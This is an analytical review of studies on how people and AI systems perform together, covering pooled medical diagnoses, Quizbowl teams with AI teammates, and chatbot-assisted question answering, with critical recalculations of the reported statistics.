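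In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave each answer more or less influence depending on how confident the person or model was on that question. Neuroscience experts and three versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023, read pairs of research abstracts, one of which GPT-4 had altered, and decided which one reported the real results. A formula multiplied each choice by the confidence in it and a fitted weight, then added up the products.

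The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding an expert improved every team of models. Pairing a model with an expert also worked better than pairing it with another model. When the researchers ignored confidence, teams with an expert no longer reliably beat teams of models. (In a second experiment, with the distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' study, ignoring confidence did no harm to teams of people and machines.)

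Yáñez and colleagues left out the models that did best on this test, because combining answers with a far superior model might have brought no benefit. Their result shows that a slightly weaker partner can help, but not how much experts could add to the much stronger models of late 2026.

The largest success comes from medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 responses from physicians, most of whom were still in training. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed up to five possible diagnoses for the same cases, and the physicians could also give ranked lists.

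A program first matched different names for the same disease. It then scored each diagnosis as 1 divided by its place on the list, so a second choice earned half a point. It multiplied each score by a weight for its source's accuracy, with one weight for each model and a single weight for all physicians, and added up the weighted scores for each diagnosis.

If three equally weighted sources each put a different wrong diagnosis first and the same correct diagnosis second, each wrong diagnosis gets 1 point and the correct one gets 1.5. The correct diagnosis then ranks first in the combined list, even though no source ranked it first. Routing between the sources' first choices could not produce this result.

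One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, although four of the five models beat the average physician. Adding more physicians improved the results further. Some of that gain comes from having more opinions. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) had already found, in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, that groups of two physicians beat individual physicians on cases from the same online platform. Zöller and colleagues therefore compared groups of equal size, and found that adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

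### Why pooling worked for diagnoses

The value of agreement as evidence depends partly on the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, two partners who are both wrong must give the same answer. The medical vocabulary that Zöller and colleagues used contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong diagnoses tend to differ from one another while correct ones match. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom put the same diagnosis first, though two wrong models did so more often. Agreement between a physician and a model was therefore good evidence that they were right.

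The physicians also knew the subject. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and a single physician supplied it in about a third of those cases. Xu and colleagues' raters were laypeople given some graduate-level questions, and the researchers acknowledge that experts might have produced a different result.

Uniform tasks may have helped too. The medical cases, the neuroscience abstracts and the fact-checking ratings each posed one kind of question, so a weight or confidence level learned on some of them probably applied about as well to the rest. Shi and colleagues fitted each routing rule across several very different tasks, then also applied it to two sets that weren't used in the fitting. None of these studies changed one of these features while holding the others fixed, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

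Seeing a model's list of diagnoses before deciding also doesn't guarantee that people will do better. In the radiology experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians who saw a model's list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher than those who worked without a model, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 9. Zöller and colleagues' physicians answered without seeing any model's answers, so those answers couldn't influence their errors.

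The gain in medicine will probably shrink as models improve. Adding physicians helped the weakest of the five models most and the strongest least, and all five are now at least two years old. Zöller and colleagues caution that the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, so the benefit in an ordinary clinic could be smaller. To reduce the cost, they suggest consulting another physician only when the first disagrees with the models or has low confidence.

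## Trivia players with AI teammates

Someone working with an AI system makes two decisions about relying on it. *Delegation* is deciding whether to let the system act before seeing what it will do. *Adoption* is deciding whether to use its answer after seeing it. A person can be good at one and bad at the other, because delegation depends on judging the system's record and adoption depends on judging a particular answer. Quizbowl tests both, since an AI teammate can buzz on a tossup without asking anyone but only gives advice on a bonus.

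### Guesses, evidence and highlighted words

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, ran an early test of adoption with a program much simpler than a language model. It searched Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions for the text most similar to the clues so far, and offered that text's label as its answer. Only the human player could buzz. The question appeared word by word, and every four words the program updated up to three kinds of help:

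- *Guesses* were its ten best answers, with a score for each.
- *Evidence* was a set of passages from the documents behind its top guess.
- *Highlights* marked the words in the question that also appeared in those passages.

Each kind could be on or off, and the researchers randomly chose one of the eight combinations for each question. They excluded players who answered very few questions, which left 1,983 answers from 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts and 600 from 30 online workers.

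A regression estimated how much each combination of displays changed the chance of a right answer, controlling for the player and the question. Highlights helped experts most, and evidence helped novices most. Experts, but not novices, gained an extra benefit from seeing highlights and evidence together. For novices, guesses and evidence together helped less than their separate effects would suggest. The novices' 600 answers come to only 75 per combination, so the ranking of displays for novices is uncertain.

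Help had a clearer effect on timing. Novices playing without it buzzed much later than experts. Help brought them to about the same point, but they were still less accurate. They got more questions right early on, but also made more early mistakes. The regression compares players who buzzed at the same point in a question, so it leaves out whatever accuracy the novices lost by buzzing sooner.

Good evidence could help experts answer much earlier. On a question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three experts saw a passage about his refusal to pay a poll tax, and all three answered correctly before half of the question had appeared. No expert without the passage answered correctly until 72% had appeared. But three other experts rejected a correct guess of Copernicus. The supporting passage said that the preface to his book "was not actually by him", which fitted the clue but looked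 at a glance like evidence against him.

Novices were worse than experts at telling good advice from bad. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experts knew enough to overrule the program and could glance at the evidence without losing track of the question. This seems plausible, because a passage that shares a few words with the question looks relevant to anyone who doesn't know the subject, even if it is about a wrong answer.

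However, the two groups played under different conditions. Experts competed against each other, with prizes for finishing the set, while novices played alone for pay. Experts answered an average of 66 questions each and novices 20, so experts had more chances to learn when the program failed. Some of the difference could come from practice or motivation.

Experts in 2019 could also answer about as many questions as the program could. In May of that year, four former *Jeopardy!* champions beat a Quizbowl system from the same research group 190 to 160 (Carroll, 2026, *Can AI and People Play Nice?*). By 2025, the AI teammates could usually answer more questions than the players.

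### The 2025 tournaments

Gor and colleagues ran two tournaments in June 2025, one in person and one online. The 23 players had competed for 3.2 years on average, and several had appeared on national game shows. They formed nine teams and played 24 games, each with 20 tossups and 20 three-part bonuses. The researchers recorded 387 decisions on tossups and 1,440 on bonus parts.

Outside participants built the AI agents in a four-week open competition. Gor and colleagues count 16 agents but list eight AI teammates, each with one program for tossups and another for bonuses, so the 16 agents are probably these programs. Some tossup programs used GPT-4.1. The strongest models in the bonus programs were GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and several bonus programs used only smaller models. The agents' accuracy on the tournament questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

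Before each round, teams took turns choosing two AI teammates, starting with the lowest-scoring team. In the online tournament and the playoffs, they chose before each game instead. The players knew the agents only by nicknames such as Magicarp and RodeRunner, so they had to judge for themselves how good each one was.

### Judging an AI teammate's skills

People without such experience tend to expect too much of AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. The researchers chose language models that scored about as well on each topic as the people they were compared with, so a higher rating for the AI would reflect workers' beliefs about AI rather than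 its performance.

Workers who got no feedback expected the other person to score 0.8 points higher than they did, out of 12, and the AI to score 3.0 points higher. The remaining workers learned the true scores after every set and adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets. After all 16 sets, they still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 points above an equally good person.

Workers also expected an AI to be about equally good at everything. At first, those paired with a low-scoring AI overrated it as a whole but underrated it on maths and video games. When they saw its results, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, including these two. They came to see some differences between topics, but not enough. Someone who expects an AI to be equally good at everything will consult it too often on its weak subjects and too rarely on its strong ones, which wastes much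 of the complementarity between person and AI.

Unlike the workers, tournament players had to act on their estimates, and they seem to have judged the agents' overall quality fairly well. Teams' preference ranking of the agents correlated with the points they earned at 0.76 in person and 0.57 online, where 1 would be a perfect match. With eight agents in each tournament, the online result could be due to chance.

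### Muting

Teams in these games delegated buzzing to an AI teammate unless they muted it, which they could do at the start of a game or between questions. A muted agent could not buzz for the rest of the game, but the team still saw its advice on bonuses, so players could reject its timing and keep using its knowledge. One agent heard a clue about "a large-headed man with a multi-colored top hat" and buzzed with Willy Wonka, at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the agent.

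The AIs were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes and the players on 20.0%. Gor and colleagues take this as a sign that people were better calibrated, but error rates also depend on when each side buzzed. People answered before any AI on only 17.9% of tossups, so the AIs were probably attempting harder clues. A fair comparison would use buzzes made at the same point in the question.

The researchers estimated how many tossup points each team would have scored if it had never muted its AIs. Eight of the nine teams did better by muting. On average, teams achieved 79% of the gain they could have made from muting if they had known in advance how every question would go. The ninth team was strong at trivia but muted its AIs too much.

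These estimates have two gaps. When an AI buzzes early and gets it wrong, nobody can know whether a human teammate would have answered correctly later. The estimates also leave out bonuses. Winning a tossup earns a bonus, on which these teams average about 25 points, and a wrong buzz may give that bonus to the other team. Including bonuses could change the value of muting considerably.

Teams muted an agent at the best moment only 9% of the time. They were late in 73% of cases, which is hard to avoid because players need to see an agent fail before they have a reason to mute it. In the other 18%, they were early by an average of 9.8 questions. Gor and colleagues also state that muting came 3.4 questions too early overall, but this can't be right. If 18% of decisions were 9.8 questions early, the overall average could be at most 1.8 questions early. Perhaps they meant 3.4 questions late.

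### Advice on bonuses

Comparing the players' first guesses, the AI teammates' answers and the teams' final answers gives five scores:

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The players' first guess | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI teammates, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI teammate on each question | 77.6% |
| A correct answer whenever the players or either AI had one | 81.2% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

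The third and fourth rows are oracle accuracies. The difference between them shows that people's own knowledge was rarely essential. Players had a right answer that both AIs lacked on just 3.6% of the questions, even though the question writers had targeted known AI weaknesses.

Choosing between the AIs mattered much more. Always picking the right AI instead of a random one added 18.2 points. When players didn't know the answer themselves, they picked the right AI's answer 83.3% of the time. Their final answer differed from both AIs' answers only 7.7% of the time.

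Skill at trivia didn't predict skill at using the AIs. The teams that best balanced over-reliance and under-reliance were middling at trivia. One strong team ignored too much good advice, and one weak team accepted too much bad advice.

### Did the teams achieve synergy?

Gor and colleagues say they mostly did. The teams scored 81.7%. Picking the better of a team's two AIs each time would have scored 77.6%, and neither AI could have scored higher than that alone. The result is less impressive next to the best agent in the tournament, which scored about 80%. A team that copied that agent would have come within about two points.

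Part of the remaining margin may come from how answers were marked. The teams' final score is higher than the 81.2% they could have reached using only the players' and AIs' initial answers, so discussion must have produced some new correct answers. Gor and colleagues report that teams found the correct answer in 5.5% of cases where neither the players nor the AIs had been right.

Some of these were probably real discoveries, and others may have come from explanations that mentioned the right answer beside a wrong guess. Still others could have arisen because judges marked the players' answers while a program marked the AIs'. If the program wrongly rejected an AI's correct answer and the team adopted it, the team would get credit for finding an answer that the AI had already given.

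The size of the improvement over people alone is also uncertain. The players' first guess earned no points, and they knew that help was coming, so they had little reason to work hard on it. The final answer gave them a second chance to think, and no comparison group had that chance without AI advice. Second thoughts are unlikely to explain most of the 39-point gain, but they could explain some of it.

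A few players also had links to the study. QANTA, the research project that ran the tournaments, lists one of the paper's co-authors on a prize-winning team in its *2025 Competition Results*. Two people whom the paper thanks for writing questions also won prizes. If any of them played on questions they had already seen, the players' scores would be a little too high.

For a team choosing an AI partner today, the age of the models matters more than any of this, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 are far behind the models of late 2026. If a stronger model had correctly answered some of the 3.6% of questions that only people got right, the players' knowledge would have added even less.

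### Recounting the reliance errors

Gor and colleagues report that teams under-relied on the AIs 3.9% of the time (39 missed corrections out of 998 cases) and over-relied on them 1.7% of the time (11 abandoned right answers out of 666). The figures in the conference proceedings are 3.7% and 1.5%.

These denominators don't fit the paper's definitions. The 998 cases should be those where the players were wrong and an AI offered the right answer. The 666 should be those where the players were right and at least one AI was wrong. No case can belong to both groups, yet they total 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions in the study.

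The 666 also include many cases in which neither AI could have misled the players, because both confirmed a right answer. The two AIs gave the same answer in 421 cases, and there were only 62 in which neither agreed with the players, so both AIs were right in at least 359 (421 − 62). Excluding the cases where both were right leaves between 245 and 307, which raises the over-reliance rate to between 3.6% and 4.5%.

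The under-reliance rate also rises, to 5.6%. Gor and colleagues report elsewhere that players who were wrong adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time. The two kinds of error were therefore closer in frequency than they appear from the 3.9% and 1.7% figures.

Carroll, writing for the University of Maryland, summarises the study as finding that people believe in themselves less than they should. The counts don't support this, since teams missed corrections more than three times as often as they abandoned right answers. An earlier university article, Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*, fits the counts better. It reports that the researchers had expected players to rely too much on AI, and were surprised by how often skilled players stuck to their own answers and were right.

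The counts may miss some over-reliance because they use only the guess the team agreed on. QANTA describes a question whose answer was Luxembourg City. Some teams had discussed Luxembourg but moved away from it when the AIs suggested Bonn and Brussels. If Luxembourg was one player's idea and never became the team's guess, the data would show the team as wrong from the start.

### When the AIs agree

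One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams chose the answers they did when they changed their minds. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper:

| Reason for the choice | Decisions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both AIs agreed | 375 | 100% |
| The players' own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| An AI's explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
| No clear reason | 22 | 50.0% |
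| An AI's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| An AI's stated confidence | 11 | 54.5% |

The perfect score for agreement comes from how the researchers selected the cases. They included a decision only if the players or at least one AI had been right at first, so they excluded cases where the players were wrong and both AIs agreed on a different wrong answer. In the remaining cases, adopting the AIs' shared answer could fail only if the players abandoned a correct guess.

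The 100% therefore means that no team abandoned a right answer because both AIs agreed on a wrong one. It doesn't show that two agreeing AIs are always right, because it leaves out the 18.8% of questions that nobody got right at first.

The paper's text says that over-reliance rose above 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, but the accompanying counts show that all 11 instances of over-reliance happened when the AIs gave different answers. The figure above 10% seems to come from the 62 cases in which neither AI agreed with the players, whether or not the AIs agreed with each other.

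The low score for stated confidence is weak evidence because it comes from only 11 cases, 6 of which were right. Stated confidence could be considerably more useful than that, or it could be misleading.

Agreement from one AI could also mislead a team. In 31 cases, the players were wrong, one AI gave the same wrong answer, and the other AI was right. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of them (64.5%). Those 20 cases made up about half of all missed corrections. Gor and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias.

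Keeping an answer when one AI agreed and the other didn't may have been a sensible policy that sometimes failed. The same counts include at least 183 cases in which the players were right, one AI agreed, and the other was wrong. A team that always followed this policy would have been right in at least 183 of these 214 cases, or 86%. To do better, players would have needed a way to recognise the 31 exceptions.

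### Learning over the rounds

As the tournaments went on, teams' errors on bonuses fell from 28% to 18%. When the AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. Gor and colleagues argue that the players had learned to tell good answers from bad, because teams that simply deferred to the AIs would have stayed near 50%.

Other things changed between rounds, though. Each game had questions on a different theme, so the later questions may have suited the players better. The last rounds were knockout games, which weaker teams didn't reach, and the playoff rules made it easier for teams to get their preferred agents. A cleaner test would shuffle the order of the question sets and follow only teams that played every round.

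### What makes an explanation convincing

Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations, such as length, quotation marks and the use of words like "might". They then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right, and how well it predicted which of two explanations the players chose.

The best predictor of a right answer was how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question, with 76% accuracy. Coherent reasoning reached 72%, while always predicting that the AI was right would have scored about 59%. Players relied on other features. Whether an explanation contained quotation marks predicted their choice 70% of the time, and similarity to the wording of the question did so 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Both features are weak predictors of whether an answer is right. Citing specific clues as evidence was the only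 feature among the strongest predictors of both correctness and players' choices.

GPT-4o rated understanding and coherence after the games, and it may have known many of the answers. A rater who knows the right answer will find more understanding in an explanation that reaches it. The players had to judge without that advantage, so it would be unfair to conclude that they ignored the best signs.

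Some players did look for evidence. On one question, Magicarp agreed with a team's guess at 95% confidence, while the other AI gave a different answer at 80%. The players found the other AI's citation of the question more convincing, switched to its answer, and were right. Across the tournaments, players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues. The researchers didn't assign explanations at random, so the difference could partly be because AIs cite clues better on easier questions.

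### The 2026 tournament

QANTA scheduled the next tournaments for 27 and 28 June 2026 and added photographs, diagrams, maps and artworks to the questions. QANTA's *Human Teams* lists people playing alone and AIs playing alone as opponents for the mixed teams. These opponents' scores would provide comparisons that were missing in 2025.

QANTA's new *Human Rules* also halve the points for a correct bonus answer, from 10 to 5, if the team has looked at the AI's answer. A team that looks can also earn 1 point by declining to answer when nobody had it right. Ignoring that 1 point, looking raises a team's expected score only if the AI would more than double its chance of being right. A team that expects to be right 80% of the time with help does better answering alone whenever it is more than 40% sure.

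At the 2025 success rates, never looking would earn an average of 4.3 points per question (42.8% of 10), and always looking would earn 4.1 (81.7% of 5). Because these averages are almost equal, the choice is a good measure of how well players know their own limits, and teams will mostly seek advice on questions they find hard. Their accuracy after looking therefore can't be compared directly with the 81.7% from 2025.

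On tossups, teams can let the AI buzz freely or mute it. They can now also watch its confidence and buzz for it, so people control the timing and the AI supplies the answer.

The top system on the competition's leaderboard still used models from the GPT-4.1 family. Das and Provath (2026), in *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*, report that it answered 89.1% of bonus parts correctly by itself. The 2025 teams scored lower with AI help, but on different questions.

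Its confidence was less dependable. Das and Provath let it buzz on a tossup only when its stated confidence was at least 90%. Every such buzz was correct on a small trial set, but only 72.5% were correct in the official evaluation, barely above the 2025 agents' 70.6%. A human teammate who relied on that stated confidence would have trusted the system too much.

Das and Provath also shortened the system's explanations on bonuses, because long or hedged ones had made people less willing to take its advice. If a system is right nine times out of ten, taking its advice more often will usually help. But the hedges may have warned people about the wrong answers, and a higher acceptance rate doesn't show whether people can still recognise them.

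## Answering questions in conversation with a model

An AI teammate in Quizbowl gets the same clues as the players, but a chatbot gets only what its user types. The user has to decide what to ask, which facts to mention and when to stop, and any of these decisions can keep them from getting an answer that the model would have given to the full question.

In 2022, Mina Lee and colleagues introduced HALIE, an early framework for scoring such conversations. It covered five types of task, and its question-answering study used only 30 questions from the MMLU benchmark. *ChatBench* extended that study to 396 questions.

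### Turning a benchmark into conversations

Chang and colleagues took questions from five parts of MMLU: elementary maths (95 questions), high school maths (95), college maths (38), conceptual physics (84) and moral scenarios (84). They recruited 650 workers in the United States, who each answered three questions alone and then nine with an unnamed chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, and randomly chose whether the worker would try those nine questions alone first or go straight to the chatbot.

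Workers earned $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer. They had to send at least one message per question, and the interface stopped them from copying and pasting the question. Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who has a question in their head and no text to paste. But the restriction also made long questions tedious to enter, which probably lowered the pairs' accuracy somewhat.

Each model also answered every question 50 times by itself. Its accuracy in a subject differed from the user-model pair's by an average of 21 percentage points when it could reply only with a letter, and by 10 points when it could reply freely. About half of the mismatch between benchmark and conversation therefore came from restricting its replies to a letter.

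These are the percentages of correct answers, with free-text replies for the model alone:

| Subject | Chatbot | Person alone | Model alone | Straight to the model | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 78 | 99 | 92 | 90 |
| High school maths | GPT-4o | 41 | 85 | 70 | 73 |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 28 | 73 | 52 | 52 |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 55 | 97 | 84 | 84 |
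| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73 | 72 | 79 | 78 |
| Elementary maths | Llama | 81 | 88 | 86 | 90 |
| High school maths | Llama | 45 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
| College maths | Llama | 40 | 41 | 46 | 48 |
| Physics | Llama | 46 | 62 | 67 | 73 |
| Moral scenarios | Llama | 79 | 49 | 72 | 74 |

In maths and physics, people with GPT-4o did much better than people alone but 7 to 21 points worse than GPT-4o alone. They scored higher than both only on moral scenarios, and that difference could be due to chance. In physics, people with Llama scored as much as 11 points higher than either people or Llama alone, which could also be due to chance. On moral scenarios they scored far above Llama but slightly below people alone, so some of them may have given up good answers for Llama's worse ones.

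The college maths results are especially noisy. Before consulting a model on those questions, one group of workers scored 28% and the other 40%, although the groups differed only by chance.

Asking people for a first answer made little difference with GPT-4o. With Llama, scores were 2 to 6 points higher in all five subjects when people gave a first answer. Working on the problem first may have helped them catch the weaker model's mistakes, but the difference in each subject is small enough to be due to chance.

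### Why solo scores were a poor guide

Across questions, the model's free-text accuracy correlated with the pair's accuracy at only about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that, given the small number of answers per question, the correlation would have been 0.88 to 0.94 if the pairs had been as accurate as the model on each question. Predicting the pair's accuracy from people's solo accuracy as well as the model's raised the correlation to 0.55 when people answered first and 0.63 when they went straight to the model.

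Two questions can therefore have the same solo scores but very different joint scores. One may be easy to summarise in a message, while the other depends on a detail that users tend to leave out. Replies also differ in how easily users can check them.

A benchmark would be a faithful model of a conversation if the user restated the question almost exactly, the model answered, and the user submitted that answer. This happened in just 34% of the conversations. (GPT-4o classified them, so the figure depends on its judgement.)

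On balance, help from a model improved people's answers. When people answered on their own first, they then corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. But people working with GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. For Llama, the figures were 39% and 44%.

### Where the right answers went

To find out how conversations go wrong, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts. Over 300 conversations about these questions ended in a wrong answer. In nearly two-thirds of them, GPT-4o did not give the user a clear, correct answer. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. In the remaining 36%, it gave the right answer but the user submitted a different one.

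The researchers mostly blame the users' wording. In 69% of the failed conversations, the first real message wasn't a near-exact version of the question, and it often left out something essential. This explanation is plausible, but testing it requires the same percentage for successful conversations. Only 34% of all conversations met all three conditions for mirroring a benchmark, so up to 66% could have begun with such a message. If the true share is close to 66%, loose wording was hardly more common in the failures than in conversations overall.

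Users and models together also correctly answered some questions that the model almost always got wrong alone. GPT-4o gave the right answer during 49% of these conversations, and Llama did so in 43%. In about 10%, the model started with a wrong or unclear answer and later reached the right one. When the model never gave the right answer, the user still chose it, perhaps sometimes by guessing among the four options.

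The loss can be much larger when the user doesn't start with a clearly defined question. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study by Bean and colleagues of 1,298 members of the public. The models alone identified the correct medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

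Hua and colleagues examined the start of such conversations. They wrote four cases in which a patient begins with a vague, harmless-sounding message and reveals the danger later. In one, the patient opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". Several messages later, the patient reveals that they have diabetes, have skipped their insulin and are breathing abnormally, which could mean diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication.

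In July 2026, the researchers gave these cases to OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply recommended self-care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about chronic illness or medication. The patient had left out the decisive fact, but a patient who blames food poisoning has no reason to mention insulin, so the failure was partly due to the replies.

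Telling the models to ask a few urgent questions before giving advice reduced premature recommendations from 9 to zero. Even so, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. Hua and colleagues wrote the cases to elicit premature recommendations and ran each case only once per model and condition, so the counts don't estimate how often models make this mistake with real patients.

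Background knowledge seems to help a lot. In a randomised trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model were correct and none of those without it were. Medical students know which findings to report and can tell whether a suggested diagnosis fits them. But the cases were already written up, so the trial left out the stage at which Hua and colleagues' patients were most at risk.

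### A separate skill for working with AI

If so much depends on the user, some people may be better at working with a model than their solo scores suggest. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested this with a form of item response theory (IRT) that estimates two latent skills for each person, θ for answering alone and κ for answering with AI.

In the one-scale formula from earlier, suppose two people have θ = 0, so each has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 without AI. If their values of κ are 0.5 and 1.5, their chances with AI are 62% and 82%. A single skill per person couldn't represent that difference. Riedl and Weidmann's full model also includes changes in a person's behaviour from one question to the next. It is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each skill instead of one best guess.

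Riedl and Weidmann analyzed data from 667 people using GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. The models and subjects match *ChatBench*, so this is probably a second analysis of largely the same conversations, not independent confirmation. They estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. People with high solo ability still did best with AI, but people with low solo ability gained most, partly because someone who already gets 85% right can't gain more than 15 points.

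They call these gains synergy, but the gains are measured against the person alone, so they are augmentation. The estimates are larger than the differences in *ChatBench*'s own scores, which average about 20 points for GPT-4o and 9 to 12 for Llama when subjects are weighted by their number of questions. One likely reason is that the IRT curve is steepest near 50%, so the gain for a typical person on a typical question is larger than the average gain over easy and hard questions. This may not explain the whole difference.

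The choice of baseline has misled at least one reader of *ChatBench*. In that paper, GPT-4o alone scored about 87% when it could reply in free text and 71% when it could reply only with a letter. A company blog post, *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), reports that people with Llama beat GPT-4o alone, 78% to 71%. That 71% matches the letter-only score, and the free-text score is well above the 78% for people with Llama.

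The evidence for two skills is stronger. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports a later version of the analysis, which compares how well different assumptions predict answers, measured by expected log predictive density. Allowing θ and κ to differ improved this measure by 50.9, about five times the standard error.

Working well alone and working well with AI can be different skills and still be closely related. The people who did best alone also did best with AI, so the blog post's title goes well beyond the evidence.

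### Perspective-taking

Riedl and Weidmann link κ to *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else knows and needs to be told. People who showed more of it did better with AI but no better alone. The blog post's examples of messages that show it include "I'm a beginner in physics" and a question about whether the model could be wrong. Messages that don't show it include "answer this question" with no question attached.

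A person's perspective-taking also varied between questions, and the model's replies were better when the person did more of it. Riedl told Northeastern University that perspective-taking affects how people write their prompts, which leads the AI to write better answers. This fits the results of *ChatBench*, where most of the losses occurred before the model had given a right answer.

Riedl and Rosas argue that people and models together produced information about the answers that neither had separately. Their main evidence is that people improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, by 0.80 on the analysis's scale (plausible range 0.59 to 1.01). They conclude that people weren't just copying the AI's answers.

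A model that can't solve a question alone may still solve it in conversation with a user. *ChatBench* found that on questions the models got right less than 10% of the time alone, they still supplied the right answer in nearly half of the successful conversations. In those conversations, the user made a real contribution by writing a prompt that helped the model find the answer, but could then have copied that answer.

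Riedl and Rosas also report that someone with no perspective-taking would get no benefit from AI. Their estimate for such a person is −0.07, but the plausible range runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so the benefit could be almost as large as the 0.80 above.

### What else the second skill could be

Perspective-taking didn't predict solo scores, which counts against motivation as an explanation for high κ. If people with high κ were just trying harder in general, they should also have done better alone, where a right answer earned the same bonus. In *ChatBench*'s pilot studies, adding the bonus made conversations slightly longer and raised accuracy by only 3 points on average.

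Motivation could still be specific to chatting. Someone who retyped each question in full and accepted GPT-4o's answers would have scored about 87%, higher than the average pair. A high κ with GPT-4o might therefore partly reflect careful typing and a willingness to defer. With Llama, the same strategy would have scored about 64%, below the average pair, so judgement must have mattered more. Each worker used only one chatbot, so the data can't show whether the same people would do well with both.

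Practice with chatbots is harder to rule out, because regular users may have learned to give context and to challenge doubtful replies. Practice can't explain why the same person gets better replies on some questions than on others, since a person's experience barely changes in half an hour. But time and effort do vary between questions. A person who spends longer on a question may write a more considerate message, get a better reply and check it more carefully. Perspective-taking would then be one of several signs of effort.

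Another limitation is that *ChatBench* workers who went straight to the chatbot answered only three questions on their own, so each worker's θ is very uncertain, even if the average across hundreds of people is not.

A better test would measure theory of mind separately from the chat, record earlier chatbot use and time per question, and check whether theory of mind still predicts joint accuracy after accounting for both. Each person would use two different models on different days. Better still, the researchers could randomly assign half the participants to practise explaining what they know and need, and the other half to do the same amount of ordinary chatbot practice.

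### Simulated users

Experiments with people are expensive, so Chang and colleagues also tried replacing the user with GPT-4o. Their simulator reads a question, writes an opening message to the chatbot, and after each reply either writes another message or submits an answer. They compared a basic version with one they had fine-tuned (trained further) on real conversations about 237 of the questions. Both versions then held ten conversations about each of the other 159 questions.

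| Method | Correlation with real pairs, GPT-4o | Correlation with real pairs, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Basic simulator | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The basic simulator predicted real results worse than the model's solo score did, because it rarely made human mistakes and so greatly overestimated how well the pairs would do. Fine-tuning partly fixed this, but for Llama the fine-tuned simulator improved on the solo score by only 0.04, and the solo score needs no human data. The test questions also covered the same five subjects and the same two chatbots as the fine-tuning data, so the simulator may do worse with a new model, which is where an evaluator would most want to use it.

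Simulated users are now part of larger evaluations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5 to play users with set personalities and hidden goals. A second model checks whether repeated conversations cover the planned objectives. This is a useful check of consistency, but a consistent simulator can still write far clearer messages than people do. To detect this, evaluators need to compare the simulated messages with a sample of real conversations.

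### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Two studies from 2026 found that people working with a model did as well as the model alone, or better. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) tested assistants that look up documents before replying, built on models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. People using the assistants answered more accurately than the assistants did alone. The improvement was larger with the 8-billion-parameter model than with the 70-billion one, and large enough to close the gap between them, much as Llama had narrowed its gap with GPT-4o in *ChatBench*. Users mostly didn't rate the more accurate assistants higher than the smallest one, so satisfaction surveys would have missed the difference in accuracy.

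*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions. Access to language models raised their adjusted accuracy from about 5%, with ordinary internet access, to over 17%. On a virology test, scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. Novices with models often scored close to or above what the models scored alone.

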